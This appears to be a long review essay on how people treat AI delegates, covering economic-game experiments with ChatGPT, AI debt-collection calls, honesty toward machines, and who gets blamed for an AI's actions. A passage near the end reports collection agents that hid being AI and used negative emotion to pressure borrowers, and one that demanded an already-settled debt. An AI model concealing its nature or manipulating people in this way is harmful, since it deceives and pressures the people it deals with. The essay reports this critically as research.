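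The result gives delegators a financial reason to hide the AI, even if they have a duty to disclose it. Players seem to have sensed this, because they delegated 38% of their decisions when the other player would know and 41% when the other player would not. Delegation varied much more between games, from about a quarter of decisions in the Stag Hunt to more than half of decisions on whether to trust. Delegating also saved players from writing a short reason for each choice, so some may have delegated just to avoid that work.

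A counterpart would have had trouble knowing whether a decision came from ChatGPT. The 647 judges, who saw one human decision and one by ChatGPT, did no better than chance at telling them apart in four of the five games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they were right 56% of the time, because ChatGPT always cooperated. They did better when they could read the reasons given for each decision, because ChatGPT tended to write about expected payoffs, while people used plain language. Current models would probably be harder to detect.

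### The AI or the choice to send it

A borrower who offers a lender's AI less than she would offer an employee may be reacting to the AI itself, or she may resent the lender's decision to use it. The experiment can separate these explanations because in some treatments a random draw decided whether ChatGPT took over. Counterparts in those treatments had no reason to blame the person it represented for delegating.

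Counterparts scored 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour when ChatGPT had taken over at random and 0.53 when the other person had chosen to delegate to it, a difference that was not significant. Most of their reaction therefore seems to be to the AI rather than to the other person's decision to use it.

The choice to delegate may still have mattered a little. On the payoff index, players treated people better than ChatGPT by 0.04 when takeovers were random (0.69 against 0.65) and by 0.08 when they were deliberate (0.71 against 0.63). Half of the increase came from better treatment of people who could have delegated but chose to play for themselves. The difference between these gaps was not one of the eight main hypothesis tests, so it is only suggestive, but it would make sense if people give others credit for choosing to interact personally.

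The participants were also strangers who would never meet, and on average they considered delegation appropriate. People don't expect a stranger's personal attention in a one-off game for a small amount of money. Those who do expect personal attention, such as the recipient of an apology or an applicant who spent a week preparing, may react much more strongly to the decision to send an AI.

### Bargaining with people labelled as AI

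Godazgar and colleagues had people make every decision, including those attributed to an AI, so an AI's poor bargaining could not explain any worse deals. The researchers put 2,234 Americans into groups of three and told each player whether each opponent was a human or an AI. They assigned the labels themselves, and no player knew their own, so players labelled AI had no reason to behave differently from anyone else.

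Each group had to divide 12 points, and any two players could settle the division without the third by holding the same proposal for ten seconds. A point was worth 25.5p at the start of a round and lost value steadily until it was worth nothing after two minutes. Groups played ten rounds with the same members and labels.

In groups with both labels, players labelled human earned 87.9p a round on average and players labelled AI earned 72.5p, about 18% less. Players labelled AI were included in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for those labelled human. When included, players labelled AI earned 87.3p and those labelled human earned 99.6p. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 29% of the gap in average earnings to exclusion and 71% to worse terms. Checking only whether delegators can still get deals would therefore miss most of what they lose.

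Players labelled AI received worse terms from the first offer. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the human 3.33 points and the AI 2.39. Players labelled AI similarly offered the human 3.23 and the AI 2.58. Even when all three players joined an agreement, those labelled AI earned about 12p less. The gap was 22p when two of the three players appeared to be human and 12p when two appeared to be AI.

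The first offers also help test whether the side-by-side design explains how players treated ChatGPT in the two-player games. Players who faced one AI and one human opponent offered the AI about 0.80 points less than the human. Players who faced two AI opponents offered each of them about 0.49 points less than players who faced two humans offered each of theirs. Direct comparison with a human therefore seems to increase the penalty, but it does not seem to be the only cause.

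Godazgar and colleagues expected people to treat an AI more leniently when it was described as acting for a human than when it was described as independent. They found little evidence of this, with a gap of 16.0p for independent agents and 14.8p for delegates. Their equivalence test narrowly missed significance, so they could not rule out a small difference either.

This result is surprising given *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023). In its experiment with 1,198 people, players showed substantially more social concern for a machine when they knew that a human would receive its earnings than when they knew that nobody would. One possible reason is that telling players about delegation makes the beneficiary less vivid than telling them who gets the money. Another is that two reactions cancelled out, because the description of the delegate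 made players aware of a person who might lose from a low offer but who had also chosen not to play. Testing this would require a version in which a human receives the money without having chosen the AI.

The study has some limits. It excluded players who could not recall their opponents' labels, so the gap applies to people who noticed them. Some players (9.2%) said they had doubted that the AI opponents were real. Godazgar and colleagues add that reactions to artificial counterparts differ between countries. As in the games with ChatGPT, the gap varied with age, with players under 30 offering humans 0.86 points more than AIs and those aged 50 or over offering 0.47 more.

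### People who programmed their own agents

Some experiments seem to show that delegation makes people fairer. In the first of four experiments in *Social decisions and fairness change* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), 197 people divided 20 lottery tickets with someone else. Those who entered their offer into a computer agent that would act for them gave 7.22 tickets on average, while those who dealt with the other side directly gave 6.39.

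Although programming an agent made delegators more generous, the same experiment found that facing one made their counterparts less generous. People offered 7.27 tickets to a human and 6.34 to an agent that represented a human. Dvorak's and Godazgar's experiments, which measured the counterpart's behaviour, agree with this result from de Melo and colleagues.

In 2016, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch described an experiment with almost identical results in *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*. They suggested that people program agents to be fair because an agent represents them to many others and affects their reputation. By 2018 they doubted this, since their participants were anonymous and met each opponent only once. They thought instead that programming makes people consider every situation in advance and look for a rule that fits them all, which brings norms of fairness to mind.

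They tested this with 300 people who received an offer of only 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. People who decided on the spot accepted 60% of the time. Those who had programmed an agent accepted 45% of the time, and those who had written down in advance which offers they would take, without an agent, accepted 46% of the time. Deciding in advance, rather than using an agent, made people hold out for a fair share.

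In 2019 the same researchers extended the finding to self-driving cars. Carne's *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes five experiments with 1,225 volunteers, who chose between the comfort of air conditioning and the environmental benefit of leaving it off. They cooperated more when they programmed the car than when they decided directly, even if they could reprogram it during the trip. The researchers thought programming made the short-term reward less prominent.

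These agents had almost no autonomy. Participants in the ticket games specified every decision, whereas ChatGPT made its own. Someone who tells an AI assistant to get a good price on a sofa does not have to think through what would be fair to the seller, so the effect may not carry over to today's AI assistants. De Melo and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagreed, and that in some of them people programmed agents to be less fair than they were themselves. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) supports the more hopeful findings. Groups facing a shared risk cooperated more and succeeded more often when their members delegated to agents, though the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed agents with people.

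### Expected selfishness, unequal concern or unpredictability

Counterparts might treat an AI delegate worse because they expect it to be selfish, because they care less about a fair result, or because they cannot predict what it will do. The games help separate these explanations because each explanation plays a different role in each game.

In the Stag Hunt, a player's best choice depends mostly on what they expect the other player to do. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 1 + 7*p* on average and defecting earns 4 + *p*. Cooperating is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above one half, even for someone who cares only about money. The fall in cooperation from 76% to 70% suggests that some players doubted ChatGPT would cooperate, although it always did. Participants in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective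 risk dilemma* also underestimated how much artificial agents would contribute.

However, senders in the Trust Game who distrusted ChatGPT and kept their money had judged it fairly well, because it often returned little as the receiver.

Expectations cannot explain why receivers returned less to ChatGPT, because the receiver's choice ends the game and settles what they keep. If they return 2.35 units instead of 2.55, they must be giving less weight to the other side's share, or feeling less need to repay trust that came from a machine. Dvorak and colleagues found no sign that reciprocity mattered, while players said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person.

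Lower offers in the Ultimatum Game are more ambiguous. A proposer may offer ChatGPT less out of indifference or because they expect it to accept, which it did more readily than people. De Melo and colleagues removed this ambiguity with a variant called the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer. Offers were lower overall, but agents were still offered less than humans, by about as much as in the ordinary game. This is good evidence that people care less about what an agent's owner gets.

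The effect of unpredictability is clearest in the Coordination Game, where nobody can gain at the other's expense. Fewer players picked the most popular planet when they had to match ChatGPT. Their uncertainty was justified, because ChatGPT rarely picked that planet. Across all the games, players who found the AI harder to predict made choices that lowered payoffs more. But unpredictability is a weak explanation for the bargaining results, because it gives people a reason to avoid an AI, whereas most of the penalty came from worse terms in deals that included it.

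Weaker concern for the other side therefore explains the most, and mistaken expectations add to it where cooperation is risky. The explanations suggest different remedies. Experience should correct mistaken expectations, and *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports that agents built on language models avoided the usual penalty when they behaved fairly, but not when they were selfish or altruistic. Yet in Godazgar's experiment the gap hardly changed over ten rounds, although the supposed AIs were people and behaved like them. A track record may do little for a delegator whose counterpart understands the AI well enough but doesn't mind taking more from it. Making the person behind the AI more visible, as de Melo and colleagues recommend, would address this lack of concern more directly.

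### What the penalty costs a delegator

In Godazgar's experiment, players whom others believed to be represented by an AI earned about 17% less than players labelled human. Suppose a freelance designer has an AI negotiate her fee for a job. The client would pay up to £1,000 and she would accept as little as £600, so they have £400 to share. If she negotiated for herself, she would usually get half of that and charge £800. If the same 17% reduction applied to her £200 gain, she would lose £34 and charge £766.

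Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of the time she saves. If the AI saves her two hours of emails, she gives up £17 for each hour, which is a good deal if she can earn £40 an hour designing. In general, delegating is worthwhile when the value of the time saved exceeds 17% of what she would normally gain. If the amount to be shared were £4,000 and the emails took no longer, she would lose £340, or £170 for each hour saved. Delegation therefore suits long negotiations over small sums better than short ones over large sums.

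Delegation would have been a poor trade for players in the experiment. Points had lost less than a fifth of their value by the time players agreed, so a typical agreement took about 22 seconds. At nearly 15p a round, a player would have been paying about £24 an hour to avoid bargaining, compared with the study's base pay of around £6 an hour.

The example assumes that the AI bargains as well as the designer does. A delegate can reduce its user's earnings more through its own choices than through the counterpart's reaction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ChatGPT always cooperated, and 49% of counterparts cooperated with it, so it earned an average of 2.96 units for the person it represented, while the counterpart earned 6.53. Two people who each cooperated 56% of the time would have earned an average of 4.37 each. If counterparts had cooperated with ChatGPT as often as they did with a person,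 it would still have earned only 3.24. About four fifths of the loss therefore came from ChatGPT always cooperating, and one fifth from the counterparts' reaction.

People who program an agent to represent them can add to their own disadvantage. De Melo and colleagues describe a possible "double disadvantage", in which delegators treat others more fairly but are treated less fairly in return. In their last experiment, 96 people sold mobile phones to a buyer who made tough offers and hardly gave way. Those who had taught an agent how to respond reached a deal 23% of the time, compared with 44% for those who negotiated for themselves. Anyone without a deal earned nothing. This buyer would never give in, though holding out for a fair price can make sense against one who might.

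The penalty may harm large organisations less. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* gives the example of Walmart, which uses AI agents from Pactum to negotiate with human suppliers and closes deals in days instead of weeks or months. A supplier who depends on Walmart's orders can hardly punish it for sending an AI. A disabled customer who relies on an AI to phone shops has no such power over the person who answers, and cannot avoid the penalty by making the call herself.

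## Compliance: promises, honesty and obligation towards an AI

Unlike the players in the economic games, who owed each other nothing, a late borrower already owes the lender money. The lender's AI is asking her to do something she agreed to do but would rather put off. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler used interviews with Chicago residents to argue that people obey the law largely because they think the authorities are entitled to their obedience, and less because they fear punishment. He called this entitlement legitimacy and found that it depended heavily on whether people thought the police and courts followed fair procedures.

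People usually rate a procedure as less fair when an AI runs it, as in the robot-court experiments. If that makes the delegator seem less legitimate, then by Tyler's claim people should comply less with its AI than with an employee who asks for the same thing, especially when nobody can force them to. Where people think the AI is fairer, they should comply more. Tyler studied public authorities, but a lender also makes demands that it can't cheaply enforce, particularly for small sums.

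### Two experiments at a Chinese lender

The best evidence on whether people comply with an AI comes from a large online lender in China that phones customers who miss a monthly payment. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the lender's records from April 2021 to December 2023. The AI spoke in a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as synthetic. It was much less capable than a current language model, and it sorted each reply into one of seven types and answered from a script. If a borrower said he was in hospital, it might reply, "Sorry to hear that but since your debt has been delinquent", and ask him to pay at once.

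The lender's rules unintentionally created the first experiment. If a borrower had no more than 300 yuan (about $42) of principal left to repay, the AI almost always kept the case permanently. Human callers took over all larger debts by the sixth day after the due date. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so a sudden jump in repayment at the threshold must come from the rule. Choi and colleagues used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, and checked that borrowers on either side had similar credit scores, ages and education. The result applies only to debts of around 300 yuan. The AI also made most of the early calls about debts just above the threshold, so the comparison mainly reflects what happened from day 6.

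The second experiment was deliberate and covered 147,424 larger debts whose borrowers were late for the second time. The lender randomly assigned half of them to human callers throughout. For the other half, the AI called on days 2 to 5 and humans took over on day 6. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups must come from those four days of AI calls or their consequences.

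The table shows how much of the overdue payment the lender had recovered, after a discount for delay.

| Days after the due date | Just under 300 yuan: AI throughout | Just over 300 yuan: human by day 6 | Larger debts: AI, then human | Larger debts: human throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8% | 20.6% | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 41.8% | 46.8% | 38.9% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 58.1% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
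| 30 | 73.3% | 82.4% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| 360 | 82.8% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

Among the small debts, permanent AI calling left the lender 9 percentage points behind after a month and about 5 behind after a year. The gap narrowed partly because the AI kept calling almost twice a day, long after human callers had started calling less often. Among the larger debts, the AI was 12 points behind by day 5. Humans then closed most of the gap within days. It was down to 0.8 points by day 30 and hardly changed over the next eleven months.

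The final gap of 0.7 points is worth only about 10 yuan on the average overdue payment in this experiment. After subtracting callers' pay, Choi and colleagues found that the AI eventually did about as well as humans on small debts but still slightly worse on large ones. A lender could therefore have good financial reasons to delegate calls to AI even though borrowers comply less with it.

### Promises to a machine

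Callers tried to get borrowers to say when they would pay. In the randomised experiment, 65% of borrowers made such a promise the first time they answered a human caller, compared with 44% of those who answered the AI. Borrowers who promised a human were also more likely to keep their word. By the end of the day, 54% of them had paid at least something, compared with 34% of those who had promised the AI.

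The result is more striking because the two kinds of caller counted promises differently. The AI recorded only promises to pay that day, whereas human callers also accepted promises to pay the next day. One might also expect the few people who promised the AI to be the most willing to pay. A research assistant checked 100 of the promises the AI had recorded and found that 16 were not promises. If those 16 borrowers paid as often as people who had promised the AI nothing, about 37% of the genuine promisers paid that day, still far below 54%.

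A promise to the lender's AI arguably creates the same duty as a promise to its employee. Either way, the lender is owed the money and relies on the promise by holding off further calls. But a human caller who got a promise kept the case until the end of the next day, and earned credit if the borrower paid in time. A borrower who broke her promise might have to explain herself to the same person, who might also have lost some pay because of her. If she broke a promise to the AI, there was no employee who had taken the promise or lost pay over it.

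### Fewer calls and shorter conversations

Part of the gap arose because the AI waited longer between calls, not because of how people feel about machines. On the first day of calls, humans phoned each borrower 6.1 times on average and the AI phoned 4.8 times. Choi and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing human callers with each other, since some habitually waited longer between calls than others and the lender assigned borrowers to them at random. Judging by the difference this made to repayment, the AI's longer waits explain about 1.7 of the 8.8 points by which it trailed that day.

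Callers could also phone a borrower's emergency contacts, typically parents and colleagues. Before April 2022, humans did this much more often than the AI in the first four days. The lender then stopped all such calls before day 5, and the AI's repayment shortfall by day 4 fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. Part of the human advantage came from embarrassing borrowers in front of their families, so a higher repayment rate does not show that borrowers were treated better.

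The AI was also worse at conversation. Its first answered calls lasted 28 seconds on average, compared with 47 for humans. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on it within ten seconds, which suggests that few refused on principle to deal with a machine. But its calls were nearly all about the same length, whereas human calls varied, probably because humans could respond to complications. Upgrades to the AI, mainly to its speech recognition and understanding, raised the amount it collected in the first five days by 3 points, leaving most of the 12-point gap with humans.

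A reminder was enough for some borrowers. Just under 5% paid within 15 minutes of the first answered call, whether a human or the AI had phoned. The difference in payment rates emerged over the following hours, among people who needed more persuading or had to remember what they had promised.

### Nobody to look dishonest to

Shame could explain why borrowers took their promises to the AI less seriously. Someone who breaks a promise to a person risks that person's low opinion, a risk she doesn't face with a machine. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, tested a similar idea in 2013 and 2014. They asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results, and paid them 2 Swiss francs for each success. The students could lie with no risk of being caught. Some reported to an experimenter over Skype, some to an automated system that played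 recordings of the experimenter's voice, and others by online form or text chat.

Honest students would report success half the time on average. If students claim a fraction *m* of their failures as successes, the share of successes they report is *p* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, so the cheating rate is *m* = 2*p* − 1. In the second round of the experiment, students reported 54.0% successes to a person, 60.1% to the recorded voice and 61.3% on the form, which implies cheating rates of about 8%, 20% and 23%. In the first round, students who typed their results to a person in a chat cheated at a rate of 12%, so it mattered more whether a person was there than whether anyone spoke.

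Students also seemed to care whether their lies looked believable. Among those who dealt with a machine, 21% reported eight or more successes, a suspiciously high number, compared with 8% of those who dealt with a person. Believable reports of six or seven were about equally common in both groups. The same research team paid the students in every condition, so lying cost the same people money whoever took the report. The experiment is therefore a good parallel to one-sided delegation, in which the AI handles the interaction but the delegator bears the loss. However, the automated system could only play prompts and wasn't AI in any modern sense.

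Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, found in four studies that people were more inclined to behave unethically as customers when they dealt with an AI or a robot. They attributed this to people expecting to feel less guilt afterwards. Guilt concerns the wrong itself and shame depends on what a witness thinks, but feeling less of either would weaken a promise to an AI. They also found that giving the machine humanlike features reduced the effect. The recorded human voice in Zurich did not help, perhaps because a voice that only reads out prompts does not seem very human.

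### How much unfairness explains

Choi and colleagues did not ask borrowers whether the calls were fair, so their experiments cannot test Tyler's explanation directly. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, did ask, but their participants only read a transcript of a call. In late 2025, 3,514 people in Europe read about a debtor agreeing an instalment plan with either an AI or a human. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a debt collection company.

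On a five-point scale, readers rated the human call slightly fairer than the AI call (4.33 compared with 4.24), and they trusted the information equally. They reported more stigma, such as feeling judged by the caller, with the human (2.40) than with the AI (2.09). Relative to the spread of answers, the difference in stigma was nearly three times the difference in fairness. This fits the idea that borrowers comply less with an AI mainly because they feel less ashamed in front of it.

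However, the AI in these transcripts offered a reasonable plan, whereas the Chinese lender's AI pressed people to pay the same day even when they said they had no money. Real borrowers may well have found that unfair. The human transcript also included a longer wait and more pauses, which could have affected the ratings.

More than nine tenths of the 12-point gap disappeared after humans took over from the AI. This suggests that the AI had not seriously damaged the lender's legitimacy, because if it had, borrowers should have kept resisting. Shame can explain the change, since borrowers now had a person to answer to, and so can the human callers' greater skill. Unfairness might still explain the small part of the gap that remained.

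### After the humans took over

Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments. They missed the next monthly payment 62.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for those whom only humans had called, and were still 1.3 percentage points more likely to miss the twelfth. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of alienation from the company.

Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak start has the same effect. Borrowers whose first call from a human came at a weekend repaid 1.5 points less that day, and those whose first caller was inexperienced repaid 1.1 points less, but both groups caught up within days. The AI therefore seems to do unusual damage, although its first-day shortfall of 8.8 points was about six times the weekend shortfall and eight times that of inexperienced callers. The researchers acknowledge that an equally ineffective human might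 have done the same lasting harm.

The later missed payments may reflect weaker deterrence rather than a grievance. Under the lender's rules, a borrower who got the AI on her second late payment generally got it again the next time she was late, while those who had got a human got a human again. Borrowers assigned to the AI may have learned that paying late meant a few days of calls from a machine, which they did not dread. But every borrower in the experiment had dealt with a human after their first late payment, so some may have noticed that the lender had since switched them to a machine. Asking borrowers a few months later how they saw the lender would help separate these explanations.

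### Newer voice agents

AI callers have since become much better at conversation. In *Voice AI in Firms*, for example, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) found that job interviews led by AI voice agents produced 12% more job offers than interviews led by human recruiters, with humans making the hiring decisions in both cases. A newer AI should do much better than the Chinese lender's if that one failed mainly because it could not hold a conversation, but better conversation would help less if the problem was that borrowers did not care what a machine thought of them.

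*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, by Fang, Chang and colleagues, reports field experiments with a loan collection firm in which AI agents could outperform human collectors by 49% to 94%. To do so, the agents had to be pleasant to borrowers who were slightly late and express negative emotions to those who were repeatedly late. When their instructions did not suit the case, they kept following them and did worse than the humans. The agents did not disclose that they were AI, which may be why they did so well. Earlier AI callers that sold loan renewals lost most of their sales if they disclosed this at the start of the call. Fang and colleagues recommend using negative emotion strategically to get more people to pay, but a lender that does so only because it works would resemble one that is polite only while politeness is profitable.

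Debt collectors may also be unable to use everything a language model can do. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, trained a Thai voice agent to confirm that it is speaking to the debtor before mentioning the debt, to identify the creditor and to avoid prohibited language. To ensure compliance, they let it say only sentences from an approved list. The list protects borrowers from threats and invented claims but limits how the agent can respond to an unusual story, as the Chinese lender's script did.

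Refusing an AI's demand can also be justified. In May 2026, Futurism reported that a collection company's AI had pressed an American called Ben to pay $266 that he had already settled. He drew it into a sexual role-play in which his debt was a giantess, and eventually reached a human, who confirmed that he owed nothing. Few people would try that with a human employee, and Ben's lack of embarrassment fits the research on shame, but here it helped him resist a mistaken demand.

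### When workers prefer the algorithm

Tyler's prediction also covers people who find the AI fairer, such as workers at a warehouse in China. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, ran a 15-day experiment there with the online retailer Alibaba. The workers collected ordered goods from shelves, following lists of about 20 items. Half got their lists from a human distributor, and the other half scanned a barcode and believed that an algorithm had assigned the work, though the same rule assigned the lists in both groups.

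UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes a 2019 experiment with only 50 workers, in which some got their lists from an algorithm and others from a manager. Workers rated the algorithm's process as fairer by about one standard deviation, and those who got lists from it worked 16% to 18% faster. Those most sensitive to fairness gained the most speed. A second experiment with different workers gave similar results. Workers got the algorithm's lists by scanning a barcode, so some of the gain may have come from having no boss present.

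People have different worries in the warehouse than with the lender. A picker may suspect a human distributor, but not an algorithm, of giving easy lists to friends. Assigning a list of 20 items doesn't require considering a picker's personal circumstances. The algorithm also didn't ask workers to promise anything or give up money.

The benefit depends on the algorithm making decisions at least as good as a person's. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to legal analysts. The share of cases finished on time was about 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm, from a base of roughly 40%. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm did not preserve this matching. Even if the analysts had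 considered the algorithm fairer, that would not have corrected the poorer assignments.

People may also accept things from an AI that they would resent from a manager. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports this effect for pay, and notes that earlier experiments on AI management conflict. Some found that it reduced motivation because people saw it as reductionist, while others found that it raised productivity among people who valued impartiality. Extra compliance can be as troubling as a lack of compliance, because an employer could exploit this tolerance by using an AI to deliver pay cuts.

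### Predicting the effect of a delegate

Delegation should lower compliance most when the delegator relies on someone's conscience, as with promises, information nobody can check, and favours that require some sacrifice. An applicant may exaggerate more to an AI interviewer than to a manager, if the Zurich results carry over. A shop worker who tells a customer's AI that she will put an item aside may feel freer to sell it to the next person who walks in. The AI can't make her feel awkward about it, though the customer could when he arrives.

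Delegating to AI should affect compliance less when people only need a reminder. Among borrowers with small debts, those with high credit scores ended the year only about 2 points behind under permanent AI calling, while those with low scores ended further behind. Delegation should raise compliance when people suspect favouritism, can see that the AI treats everyone alike, and don't need it to understand anything unusual about them.

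A delegator can also divide the work between an AI and people. The trial registration *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* describes a Dutch experiment from 2020 and 2021 in which an algorithm chose which late borrowers the collectors should call. The lender recovered more with fewer calls than when its officers chose. Borrowers never dealt with the algorithm, so those who were called still had a person to answer to.

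Letting people choose between a human and a machine is harder to get right. In a second experiment by Maréchal and colleagues, about half the students chose to report to a machine, and those who had claimed the most successes earlier were the most likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that companies could focus audits on customers who avoid human staff. But the man who was too ashamed to tell an employee about his gambling would avoid human staff too. If the lender treated his choice as a sign of dishonesty, it would punish him for using the option that let him tell the truth.

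## Resentment and blame: who is held responsible

A borrower can agree to everything a lender's AI asks during a call and still resent the lender for the call. Repayment rates do not capture this resentment, and fairness ratings capture only part of it, because it depends on what she thinks the call shows about the lender's attitude towards her.

### What resentment responds to

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), the philosopher Peter Strawson described resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings as reactive attitudes, which are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that other people show us. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the contempt gives you a reason for resentment that the accident does not. Sometimes nearly all the harm comes from the attitude, as when a colleague pointedly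 ignores you.

According to Strawson, we expect some goodwill from everyone we deal with, but its form depends on the relationship. He described two reasons for withholding resentment, which later philosophers call excuses and exemptions. An excuse, such as "He didn't know", shows that the act did not express ill will, and we still treat the person as responsible for what he does. An exemption, such as "He's only a child", means that he is not an appropriate target of resentment. We then tend to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see him as someone to manage, treat or train. We might fight or negotiate with such a person, but we cannot really quarrel or reason with him.

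### Whom the borrower can blame

Suppose a lender's AI phones a borrower on the morning of her father's funeral. She explains this, but it calls four more times that day. She might blame the AI, the instructions the lender gave it, or the lender's decision to use an AI at all.

If the AI has no attitude towards the person dealing with it, she has nothing in it to resent. She may swear at it, but only as she might swear at a jammed printer. Anger at machines can still hurt people. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) discusses what John Danaher calls the retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for harm a machine caused but can find no suitable culprit. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, some Arizonans attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

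A lender's instructions to its AI can express an attitude, because people at the lender chose them. Suppose a borrower tells the AI she is at a funeral, and it still calls her five times that day. If the lender told the AI to call that often whatever borrowers said, she has good reason to resent the lender. If the AI misheard "funeral" and the lender could not have known, the lender has an excuse. That excuse fails if the lender knew its system often misheard people but didn't fix it because repairs would cost more than complaints. The borrower gets the same five calls in each case, so whether she should resent the lender depends on what it knew and what instructions it gave, which she cannot see.

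A person can resent the decision to delegate only if she reads an attitude into it. Strawson observed that people sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults as a refuge from "the strains of involvement". A manager who has an AI reject applicants to avoid facing their disappointment does something similar, and they could fairly resent it. A customer who has an AI phone a shop because he stammers shows the worker neither ill will nor indifference, but the worker hears only the AI and has to guess why he used it.

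Anyone who thinks recognition respect requires a human encounter may resent the decision to delegate, whatever the motive. Strangers seem to care less about that decision. In the games with ChatGPT, players showed about as much concern for a partner who had chosen to delegate as for one whose decisions ChatGPT had taken over at random.

Strawson's account also explains why an apology from the AI might not help. He wrote that asking for forgiveness is partly admitting to an attitude that others could properly resent and partly giving that attitude up. If the AI apologizes for calling during the funeral but the lender keeps the same instructions, nobody has given up the attitude.

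### Delegation as a shield

If people excuse the AI and don't consider who delegated to it, the delegator will escape blame. But if they think the delegator couldn't be bothered to deal with them, they will feel insulted on top of whatever else went wrong.

Older experiments seem to support the first prediction. *When social outcomes aren't fair* (Blount, 1995) found that people accepted unequal offers more often when a computer generated them at random than when another participant made them. A random offer can be disappointing, but it does not express anyone's opinion of the recipient.

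*The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey et al., 2003) reports brain scans of 19 people as they responded to offers to split $10. Each played ten rounds with people they had just met and ten with a computer, and the researchers made both sets of offers identical. Participants accepted every equal split. They rejected offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a region that other studies have linked to anger and disgust. This activity was greater when the participant went on to reject the offer.

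However, neither computer was an AI delegate. Blount's picked numbers at random, and Sanfey's participants had no reason to think theirs was acting for anyone. These experiments show that people mind an unfair offer less when nobody is responsible for it, but not that a person can escape responsibility by having a computer make the offer.

People can sometimes shift blame by delegating a decision to another person. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied this in a 2008 working paper, published as an article in 2012. According to Feier and colleagues' summary of the working paper, this gave decision-makers a powerful motive to delegate. In later experiments, blame shifted even when the delegate had no real power, or when the decision to delegate had already ruled out a moral outcome.

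In 2019, Feier and colleagues tested whether delegating to a machine offers the same protection. Their 149 participants at a German university each tried to solve ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide if someone else got a bonus. The delegate was another participant for about half of them and, for the rest, a simple algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and had to say in advance what they would do after each choice and outcome.

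Participants gave decision-makers a small reward on average even after a failure, so leniency meant a larger reward. In the machine group, decision-makers who had relied on their own wrong answer got an average of 8.5 units, and those whose machine had failed got 13.0, a statistically significant difference. In the human-delegate group, the corresponding averages were 7.3 and 8.3, which did not differ significantly.

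Feier and colleagues conclude that delegators may avoid punishment more easily by using machines than by using people, but their evidence for this comparison is weak. They report no direct test of whether the machine protected delegators more than a person did, and a rough calculation from their published figures suggests the difference would not be significant. Delegators whose machine succeeded also earned about 3 units more than people who succeeded alone. That difference was not significant either, but it raises the possibility that participants simply approved of using the machine and were not excusing its failures.

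Participants did not seem to expect any protection. When the delegate was a machine, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, and this difference was again not significant. The number of mistakes participants thought they had made did predict delegation.

People may also hold someone more responsible without punishing them more. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), participants considered selfish decision-makers more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a person's, but punished both about equally. Compared with no advice, advice to be selfish reduced punishment and advice to be generous increased it, whether it came from an AI or a person. Blaming an AI's advice may therefore reduce punishment, but no more than blaming a person's advice would. These results may not apply when an AI makes the decision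 alone.

### Delegation as an insult

Newer experiments have used language models that act for someone, and their results are less favourable to delegators. In the first experiment in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, 1,153 people in the UK judged decisions in the Dictator Game, in which one person divides £10 and the other has no say. They rated how socially appropriate it was to give the other person each whole-pound amount from £0 to £10. About half rated a person's decisions, and the rest rated those of a language model the person had delegated to. Participants could earn 50p for matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what they thought others approve of, which may differ from their own opinions.

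On a scale from −1 to 1, people rated eight of the 11 splits lower when the model made them, including every split that favoured its user. Offers of £2 and £4 scored 0.17 and 0.21 lower. But an equal split also scored 0.20 lower, and offers of £6 and £7 each scored at least 0.10 lower. Since these offers weren't stingy, people apparently disapprove partly of having a machine divide the money at all. They still considered an equal split the most appropriate choice, whether or not the model made it.

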